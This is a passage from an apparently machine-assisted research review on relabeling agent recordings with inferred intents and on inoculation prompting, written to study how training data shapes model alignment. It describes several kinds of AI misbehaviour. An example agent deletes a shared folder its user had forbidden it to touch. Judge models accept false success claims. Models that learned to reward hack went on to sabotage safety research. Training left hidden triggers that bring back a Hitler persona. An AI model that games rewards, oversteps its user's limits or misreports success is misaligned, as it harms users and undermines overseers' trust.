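One of Ding's examples has the same structure. A user wanted a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that was open after 9 p.m. on Sundays and had a vegan menu. The attempt failed because the city had no Michelin-starred Italian restaurant. The new request asked for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, including its rating and opening hours. According to the judges' explanation, the missing constraints are "satisfied vacuously", meaning that no answer can violate them because the request no longer includes them.

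Broken constraints made up 30.7% of the WebArena failures and 17.6% of the ToolBench failures. AgentHER treats them as minor errors, which makes sense for a restaurant's star rating but not for every limit a user might set. Suppose a user says, "Free up disk space, but don't delete anything in the shared folder", and the agent deletes files there. "Free up disk space" would be an accurate label for the recording, but a model trained on the pair would learn that deleting shared files is a good way to free up space. A relabeler that describes motives too kindly could make the deletion look even more acceptable.

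Ding's human annotators couldn't catch this because they saw only the new request. A recording can correctly and completely demonstrate that request even if the agent disobeyed its user.

AgentHER's preference pairs do contrast the new request with the original one, which should teach the model that the constraint matters. But the training rewards only the difference in how likely the recorded actions are under each request, so the model can improve by making those actions more likely under the new request without making them less likely under the original. The training data also doesn't include what the agent should have done. Zhang, Yao and colleagues' method makes the contrast more explicit, because it rewards the same response separately under the full and the shortened instruction.

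AgentHER improved success on WebArena, where many tasks include constraints, so it can't have damaged constraint-following very badly overall. But the success rate doesn't show whether broken constraints became a larger or smaller share of the remaining failures. Running Ding's failure detector on the model's attempts before and after training could show this.

A developer could also exclude recordings in which an agent broke a prohibition and relabel only those in which it failed to follow a preference. Or the developer could write the violation into the instruction, as inoculation prompting does.

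### How many bad labels are too many?

Ding argues that a small share of wrong labels does little harm. Suppose a method accepts n pairs, and a share p of them have correct labels. Let Δ be the gain from training if every label were correct, so that each correct pair contributes Δ/n. Let ε be the most harm that training could do if every label were wrong, so that each wrong pair costs at most ε/n. With pn correct pairs and (1 − p)n wrong ones,

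gain ≥ pn × Δ/n − (1 − p)n × ε/n = pΔ − (1 − p)ε

The right side is positive as long as ε is less than p / (1 − p) times Δ. Annotators rated 97.1% of AgentHER's labels as valid, so p / (1 − p) is 0.971 / 0.029, or about 33. Relabeling is therefore worthwhile as long as a wrong pair does less than about 33 times as much harm as a correct pair does good. With a single judge, precision was 94.1% and the limit is about 16.

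Ding's experiments suggest that the actual harm is well below this. Without the confidence filter, the share of wrong labels rose from 2.9% to 15.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B's advantage over training on successes alone fell from 8.7 points to 4.5. If we treat the bound as an exact equation, these two results give Δ ≈ 9.7 and ε ≈ 25, so a wrong pair does about 2.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The same values predict an advantage of 7.7 points with a single judge, close to the 7.9 that Ding measured. This estimate is rough because removing the filter also changed which pairs the model trained on and how many.

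The precision figure is uncertain because it rests on only 137 rated pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong labels runs from about 1% to 7%. At 7%, the limit drops from 33 to about 13, which still leaves plenty of room.

The bound has a bigger weakness: it assumes independent errors. Ding acknowledges this by calling it a plausibility argument rather than a guarantee. Random errors partly cancel out because they pull a model in different directions, and Cideron and colleagues' agent tolerated many of them. But errors that all point the same way can teach a model a consistent bad habit.

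At 97.1% precision, about 62 of AgentHER's 2,144 relabeled pairs would be wrong. If 107 of the pairs (5%) asked the agent to stay within a budget, and all 62 errors fell among them, precision would still be 97.1% overall but only 42% for requests with a budget. Training would then make the model worse at those requests if a wrong pair did more than about 0.7 times as much harm as a correct pair did good.

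Judge models make systematic errors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that they treat a confident closing message as evidence that an agent has finished, and on AppWorld they do the same with long, complex series of actions. The wrong pairs they accept would tend to be attempts that falsely claim success, and a model trained on them could learn to make such claims. The study measured the judges' mistakes but not this effect on training.

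The bound also measures harm as a change in the average success rate. An agent that completes more tasks but occasionally deletes a shared folder could score better and still be worse to use.

The best remedy is to measure precision separately for each kind of request and failure. Ding's sample reflected how common each type of failure was, so only about eight of the 200 WebArena pairs would have come from tool errors, too few to reveal a pattern. When Ding checked whether relabeling narrowed the range of tasks, the relabeled goals covered 14 of 18 task types, while the original successes covered 11.

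### What people do and what they want

Recordings of people, unlike recordings of software agents, often include actions that the people wish they hadn't taken. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they used to buy only small bags. Because the Doritos always disappear, the pantry orders larger and larger bags. It predicts the owner's behavior very well but makes the owner's life worse.

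Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem, in which a developer cares about a mental state, such as a preference, but has data only on behavior. More data doesn't solve it, because predicting more accurately what someone will eat still doesn't measure what they want to eat. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* that algorithms trained on behavior fail to reflect people's preferences when psychological biases affect their choices.

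The best evidence comes from a 2022 audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. The feed ranked posts from friends of another race lower, even after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the content. In India, it did the same to Muslim friends' posts in Hindu users' feeds. Yet when asked, people valued the two groups' posts about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, didn't show this pattern. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to make people's choices more biased, which supports the idea that the feed had learned from quick, automatic clicks.

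Something similar could happen when developers train agents on recordings of people at work. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and office workers presumably get tired too. If someone approves an invoice at 6 p.m. without checking the amount, "approve this invoice" is the correct label for their goal, but the recording is a bad demonstration. The model would learn to approve invoices without checking them, even though the worker would say that the amount should be checked. This is an argument by analogy, since the Facebook audit studied recommendations, not agents.

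Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the problem. One is to give more weight to deliberate actions, such as reading an article to the end, than to quick ones, such as clicking on it. Another is to survey a small group of people about what they wanted, then use their answers to interpret a much larger set of recordings. For example, if a survey found that 50-year-olds regretted eating so many Doritos and teenage athletes didn't, the pantry could treat the two groups differently without surveying everyone.

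Partial corrections can still help. People tend to click on the first search results even when later ones are better, and search engines improved once researchers measured this tendency and corrected for it.

However, a developer who corrects for people's mistakes has to decide what counts as a mistake. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* that people make serious mistakes but also have different preferences, so a single correction won't suit everyone. They propose using algorithms as "thought partners" that help people work out what they want.

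Recordings of real users also raise privacy questions. Meta's employees, for example, protested against the collection of their computer activity. A screen recording can contain passwords, medical results, or messages from people who never agreed to take part. An inferred intent can expose more than the recording did, as when a series of visits to law firms' websites becomes "find a divorce lawyer". Some research, such as *Behavior Latticing* (2026), goes beyond tasks and tries to infer users' motivations from such records. A model trained on these inferences might also repeat private details to other users.

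Cohen and colleagues propose running the inference on the user's phone. To train a shared model in the usual way, a developer would still have to collect the inferred instruction and the actions from the phone. Removing names, dates and amounts first would protect people better, but those details are often needed to tell what the user was trying to do.

### Keeping several intents open

Most of the methods in this report reduce a recording to one instruction, even when several fit almost equally well. An assistant that keeps track of the alternatives can choose an action that is acceptable under most of them, or ask when no such action exists.

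Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built an assistant called CLIPS that does the first of these. It assigns a probability to each possible goal and updates it using both the person's actions and what they say. A language model estimates how likely someone with a given plan would be to phrase a request that way. CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of an action = Σ p(goal) × cost of reaching that goal after the action

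In one puzzle, a player asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two. CLIPS unlocks the one that leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, so it can help without knowing which gem the player wants.

On 30 such puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 74%, but it chose the right keys and doors about 97% of the time. The 100 people who tried the puzzles averaged 67% and about 84% on the same measures. An assistant that used only the player's actions gave the true goal 31%, while one that used only the player's words gave it 55%. The conditions were easy for CLIPS because there were only four gems and the simulated player generally followed the kind of plan that CLIPS assumed. CLIPS considers every possible goal, which wouldn't be practical for an assistant that might receive any request.

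CLIPS doesn't ask questions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave adding them for future work, but the same calculation shows when asking would be worthwhile. The table applies it to the user who booked a sushi restaurant that is full the following week, using the probabilities from the earlier example and invented costs. It assumes that another sushi restaurant nearby has space and that one question would establish what the user wants.

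| Option | Cost if they want this restaurant | Cost if they want any sushi or any dinner nearby | Expected cost, knowing only the booking | Expected cost, knowing they filtered by cuisine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book this restaurant for another evening | 0 | 4 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Book the other sushi restaurant | 10 | 0 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| Ask first | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the assistant knows only about the earlier booking, there is a 49% chance that the user wants this particular restaurant, and it should ask. If it also knows that the user filtered the list by cuisine, the chance falls to 6%, so it should book the other sushi restaurant without asking.

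Developers could also use this approach to create training data. When two intents are about equally likely and call for different actions, the training example could show the assistant responding to a vague request with a question. When the intents call for the same action, the example could show the assistant going ahead. This would supply some of the questions that relabeled data lacks, but developers would need reasonably accurate probabilities for each intent.

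CLIPS also doesn't treat its own actions as evidence of what the person wants. If it did, it might infer from its own inactivity that the person didn't need help. Developers who train an assistant on its own users' logs face a similar problem. If the assistant suggests a restaurant and the user accepts, the booking partly reflects the suggestion, and a relabeler that ignores this will overestimate how much the user wanted that restaurant.

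## Does the stated intent change what a model learns from the same behavior?

The stated intent does change what a model learns from the same behavior. Researchers have trained models on identical responses, changing only the preceding requests, and the resulting models behaved differently even on subjects the training data never mentioned. But changing the request can hide a bad behavior instead of preventing it. The results also suggest that the most accurate inferred instruction isn't always the safest one to train on.

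### The same code, requested for a class

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on programming requests whose answers contained security holes. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the holes. The trained model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior produces bad behavior in general. *Conditional misalignment*, a 2026 follow-up by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, reports that 20% of answers were harmful, rising to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

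As a control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version showed no broad misalignment. The researchers' explanation was that an assistant could write this code without malicious intent.

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they added a sentence to the questions about preparing materials for a class and a note that the request was for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, even though the questions themselves were about things like gender roles. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the added text. GPT-4o showed little of the effect, at 0.3%.

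### Inoculation prompting

Two papers from October 2025 turned the idea behind this control into a training method called inoculation prompting. A developer edits the training examples to include an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior, leaves the responses unchanged and trains as usual. The instruction is absent when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems that they had rewritten in Spanish, in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English, often in capitals. The method also worked when the two habits appeared in different examples. A model trained on half Spanish and half French answers used Spanish about 60% of the time, but it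 reliably used French when the Spanish training examples included the instruction.

Tan and colleagues then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another contained answers that exploited a flawed grading rule, and the third contained only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced misalignment for all three. The models still learned the narrow behavior, including writing insecure code, perhaps because the instruction described general malice and not the code.

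A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) targeted the narrow behavior itself, using four small models or datasets in which a useful skill came with an unwanted behavior.

| Training data | Bad habit | An instruction that reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Code that returns the expected answer to the one test shown | Cheating on tests | Write code that works only on that test |
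| Restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance came with a high rating | Rating by topic | Give reviews that mention ambiance a higher rating |
| Math problems in which the user's answer was always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | Behave as if the user's solution is correct |
| Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Harassment | Write a very mean and disrespectful reply |

In the coding test, every training example showed cheating, but with two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. The researchers think it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions without learning to cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as one against using C#, worked much worse, as did instructions about the wrong flaw, such as one about shoe size in the restaurant reviews.

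Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing an instruction by trying several on the untrained model and picking the one that produces the most unwanted behavior. In four of the five cases they checked, the amount of unwanted behavior an instruction produced correlated with how well it worked in training, at 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, no instruction made the untrained model cheat, so there was nothing to compare. Wording can matter in ways that are hard to predict. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Anthropic's summary of the work adds that more passes over the training data sometimes weakened the effect.

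### Why a request could change the lesson

The usual explanation is that requested behavior is weaker evidence of the model's general character. Inverse planning gives the same result when it is used to infer the kind of assistant instead of the goal. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1% of assistants are malicious. A malicious assistant writes insecure code unasked 90% of the time, and a well-meaning one does so by accident 2% of the time. One unrequested piece of insecure code raises the probability of malice from 1% to 31%, and a second raises it to 95%. If the user asked for insecure code and both kinds of assistant would comply 90% of the time, the probability stays at 1% regardless of the number of examples.

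Training doesn't carry out this calculation, but Tan and colleagues propose a mechanism with a similar result. Training changes a model more when the response is surprising. For a choice between two responses, the push on the score of the correct one is

push = 1 − p(response | prompt)

Suppose a model would write insecure code 2% of the time after an ordinary request and 80% of the time after a request for insecure code. The push from training on insecure code is one minus that probability, or 0.98 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. The model has less to learn when the prompt asks for insecure code, so training puts less pressure on it to change its behavior elsewhere.

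An experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this account. They taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and then trained it on capitalized Spanish answers. Including the instruction "You are Bob" in that training suppressed Spanish about as well as including an instruction to speak Spanish. A matching instruction about Alice, a character who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect. The correlations Wichers and colleagues found also fit this account, since an instruction that already produces the behavior leaves the model little to learn.

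### Reward hacking in production training

In reinforcement learning, a model can earn a reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a program can exit before the tests run and report that nothing failed. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that models that learned such hacks in the company's training environments also became misaligned elsewhere, even sabotaging safety research. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable didn't stop the hacking, but it reduced the broader misalignment by 75–90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used the method for Claude Opus 4.6 in high-risk training settings and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

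Models that were told not to hack, but learned to hack anyway, became more misaligned. Jose (2026) describes this result in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?* but couldn't reproduce it in ordinary fine-tuning on written examples.

Attempts to repeat the main result outside Anthropic have had mixed success. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. With an instruction that approved of hacking, the models hacked but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried six instructions on a 7-billion-parameter model and found no clear benefit. On two of their tests, misalignment was highest with the instructions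 meant to prevent it. But most of the rates were low and the error bars were wide, and a commenter replying under the post agreed that the result is hard to interpret.

Results on the hacking itself also vary. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models hacked almost every time during training but almost never after the researchers removed the training instruction. Africa and Holmes cite a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues that found only partial protection.

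The approval apparently has to accompany the training examples. Before teaching models to hack, Jose and Stastny also trained them on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The models came to describe hacking favorably and defended that view in debate. But after they learned to hack, they scored 0.37 to 0.55 on misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment, but they tested only one model and a fairly small collection of documents.

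### A hidden trigger

Any instruction that appears in training but not in testing can make a behavior seem to disappear, because the model may learn to show the behavior only after that instruction. In several of the seven setups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026), irrelevant sentences such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise" also weakened what the model learned. Fixed inoculation instructions often suppressed the wanted behavior along with the unwanted one.

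To reduce this effect, Riché and Warncke replaced the fixed instruction with thousands of rephrasings. When a model was trained to answer in French without becoming playful, rephrasing restored most of the French and only slightly increased the playfulness. When a model was trained on insecure code, the rephrased instructions no longer reduced misalignment. Riché and Warncke used fairly weak models and one training run per data point. They conclude that part of the reported benefit comes from the change of prompt, though they think that inoculation mostly targets the unwanted behavior when it works well.

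This matters for inferred instructions because a relabeler writes a different instruction for each recording. Its labels would therefore act more like the rephrased instructions than like a fixed one, and might protect less. However, the requests for insecure code in Betley and colleagues' control also varied, and they still protected the model on the standard questions.

Training with a fixed instruction can still leave the behavior easy to trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The 90 questions asked for a distinctive answer format, and when a later question asked for the same format, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training usually brought this rate close to zero, but repeating the instruction after training raised it to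 nearly 100%. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the persona in many runs, though at lower rates. The model had apparently linked the persona more to the instruction's wording than to its meaning.

Two changes to the training data reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When they repeated the instruction at test time and asked unrelated questions, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if another model had written the training data, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written its own. Training on self-written data didn't help every model they tried. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, adding the reasoning behind each answer to the training data lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning probably helped by stating that the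 user wanted a wrong answer.

Both findings are relevant to inferring intent, although these experiments did not involve it. Web pages and recordings of people always come from someone other than the model being trained, which is the less favorable case. But a method like CoT-Factory could supply reasoning that explains why an action was acceptable.

### Clean examples and invented words

A developer can limit these triggers by showing the model what to do when nobody asks for the bad behavior. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) did this with clean examples, which show only the wanted behavior. They paired these with varied ordinary instructions, including some that forbid the bad behavior, and used the inoculation instruction only for the other examples. The clean examples were 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them to make up 25% of training.

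In all six setups, the models showed the unwanted behavior less often under unrelated prompts than models trained with standard inoculation did, and on average they kept more of the wanted behavior. Misclassifying bad examples as clean substantially increased the unwanted behavior, while misclassifying clean examples as bad made little difference.

A user can still bring the behavior back by asking for it in plain English. Africa and Holmes prevent this by replacing the instruction with an invented word. They add the word to the model's vocabulary as a new token and teach its meaning with about a thousand pairs of answers, each with one reckless and one sensible answer. They use the token as the inoculation instruction, then remove it before anyone uses the model. On a dataset of reckless sports advice, typing the English instruction made 32% of a Qwen model's answers misaligned after Dymkiewicz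 and colleagues' method, compared with 0.1% after Africa and Holmes's method.

The invented word hides the behavior without deleting it. An attacker with access to the weights could recover much of the behavior in one of the three models tested and part of it in another. The method failed on sycophancy and harassment, and one model also lost some of the wanted behavior. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) uses a similar token to mark hazardous biology. Without the token, the main model's accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 79% to 18%, mostly because it refused to answer, while its general knowledge score fell only from 80% to 74%.

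### When the true label isn't the safest

Suppose a relabeler finds a working upload function on a programming forum, with a security hole its author didn't notice. The table shows four instructions a developer could pair with the code, and what happened when researchers wrote similar instructions by hand.

| Instruction | Is it true? | Effect of similar instructions |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a function that saves an uploaded file." | Yes, this is what the author intended | Broad misalignment |
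| "Write a vulnerable upload function for my security class." | The hole is real, but the class is invented | Little misalignment unless a prompt mentions a class |
| "The code you write often has a subtle error." | True of this code, but not of what the author intended | Much less misalignment |
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | No, the author made a mistake | Much less misalignment, but some harmless prompts bring it back |

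Labeling the code with its author's real intention produces the worst training example, even though a good relabeler would choose that label and a judge model that checks only whether the code saves files would accept it. Falsely claiming that the intent was malicious is safer, at least on standard tests. Tan and colleagues' data on unpopular tastes is an even clearer case, since liking bad recorder music isn't evil, yet calling the assistant evil still reduced misalignment.

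A few insecure examples in a large collection would presumably do less harm than a dataset made entirely of them, though dilution can hide the damage. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on ordinary conversations mixed with 20% insecure code, it looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions. But when they asked it to format its answers as Python strings, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned.

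Even a partly false label has to describe the unwanted behavior well enough for the model to connect the two. Jose found that simple instructions failed on more realistic reward hacks, in which the code looked like a sincere attempt but secretly contained the expected answers. Asking the model to hack whenever it could made little difference. The only instruction that worked was adapted from the long prompt that had generated the data, with an example and a description of how to disguise the hack. One commenter pointed out that such a detailed prompt might reduce all learning, not just the unwanted kind. If Jose's explanation is right, a relabeler that describes behavior in detail could help, because it could write a specific instruction for each example.

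The same reasoning suggests changing the label for the agent that deleted shared files against its user's orders from "Free up disk space" to "Free up disk space, and you may delete files in the shared folder." The new label makes the deletion depend on permission, although the real user refused it. This proposal is untested, and a model trained this way might also delete files when told not to, because a permission and a prohibition share most of their words. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered the persona it prohibited. Dymkiewicz and colleagues' results suggest adding recordings in which an agent was told to leave the folder alone and did.

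A relabeler's tendency to assume kind motives could help or hurt. In the security class control, the request combined a harmless reason with an explicit request for insecure code. A label with an invented good reason might therefore be safer than an accurate one if it also includes a request for the harmful action. If the good reason replaces that request, the example would resemble the first row of the table. Accurately labeling a hostile motive also causes a problem, because pairing "help me steal these clients" with a successful theft teaches the model to help anyone who asks for that.

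In all these inoculation experiments, researchers knew which behavior they wanted to suppress before they chose the label. An automatic relabeler would have to detect the problem first, and it may miss the same security hole that the code's author missed. Dymkiewicz and colleagues' finding about sorting errors suggests that the relabeler should flag doubtful cases freely. If 100 of 1,000 recordings were bad, catching 95 of them and wrongly flagging 200 good ones would probably be better than catching 70 and wrongly flagging 10.

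Experiments that changed the instruction afterward have had mixed results. MacDiarmid and colleagues took finished attempts at coding tasks, rewrote the prompts to say that hacking was okay, and fine-tuned a model on them. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the model still became misaligned, especially in tests where it acted as an agent. This is close to hindsight relabeling, except that every attempt got the same kind of label. A method called recontextualization had better results. It collects responses to prompts that discourage bad behavior, then trains on them as if the prompts had allowed it. Unlike inoculation, which makes bad behavior look requested, recontextualization uses a false label to make good behavior look voluntary. This teaches the model to behave well even when misbehavior is allowed.

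To test this directly, researchers could take recordings with known flaws and have a relabeler write two instructions for each, one stating the likely intent and one explicitly requesting the flaw. They could then train a separate model on each set and test both models with ordinary prompts and with prompts that resemble the training labels. Until then, a developer could store the two instructions separately and use the likely intent whenever an assistant needs to understand its user.
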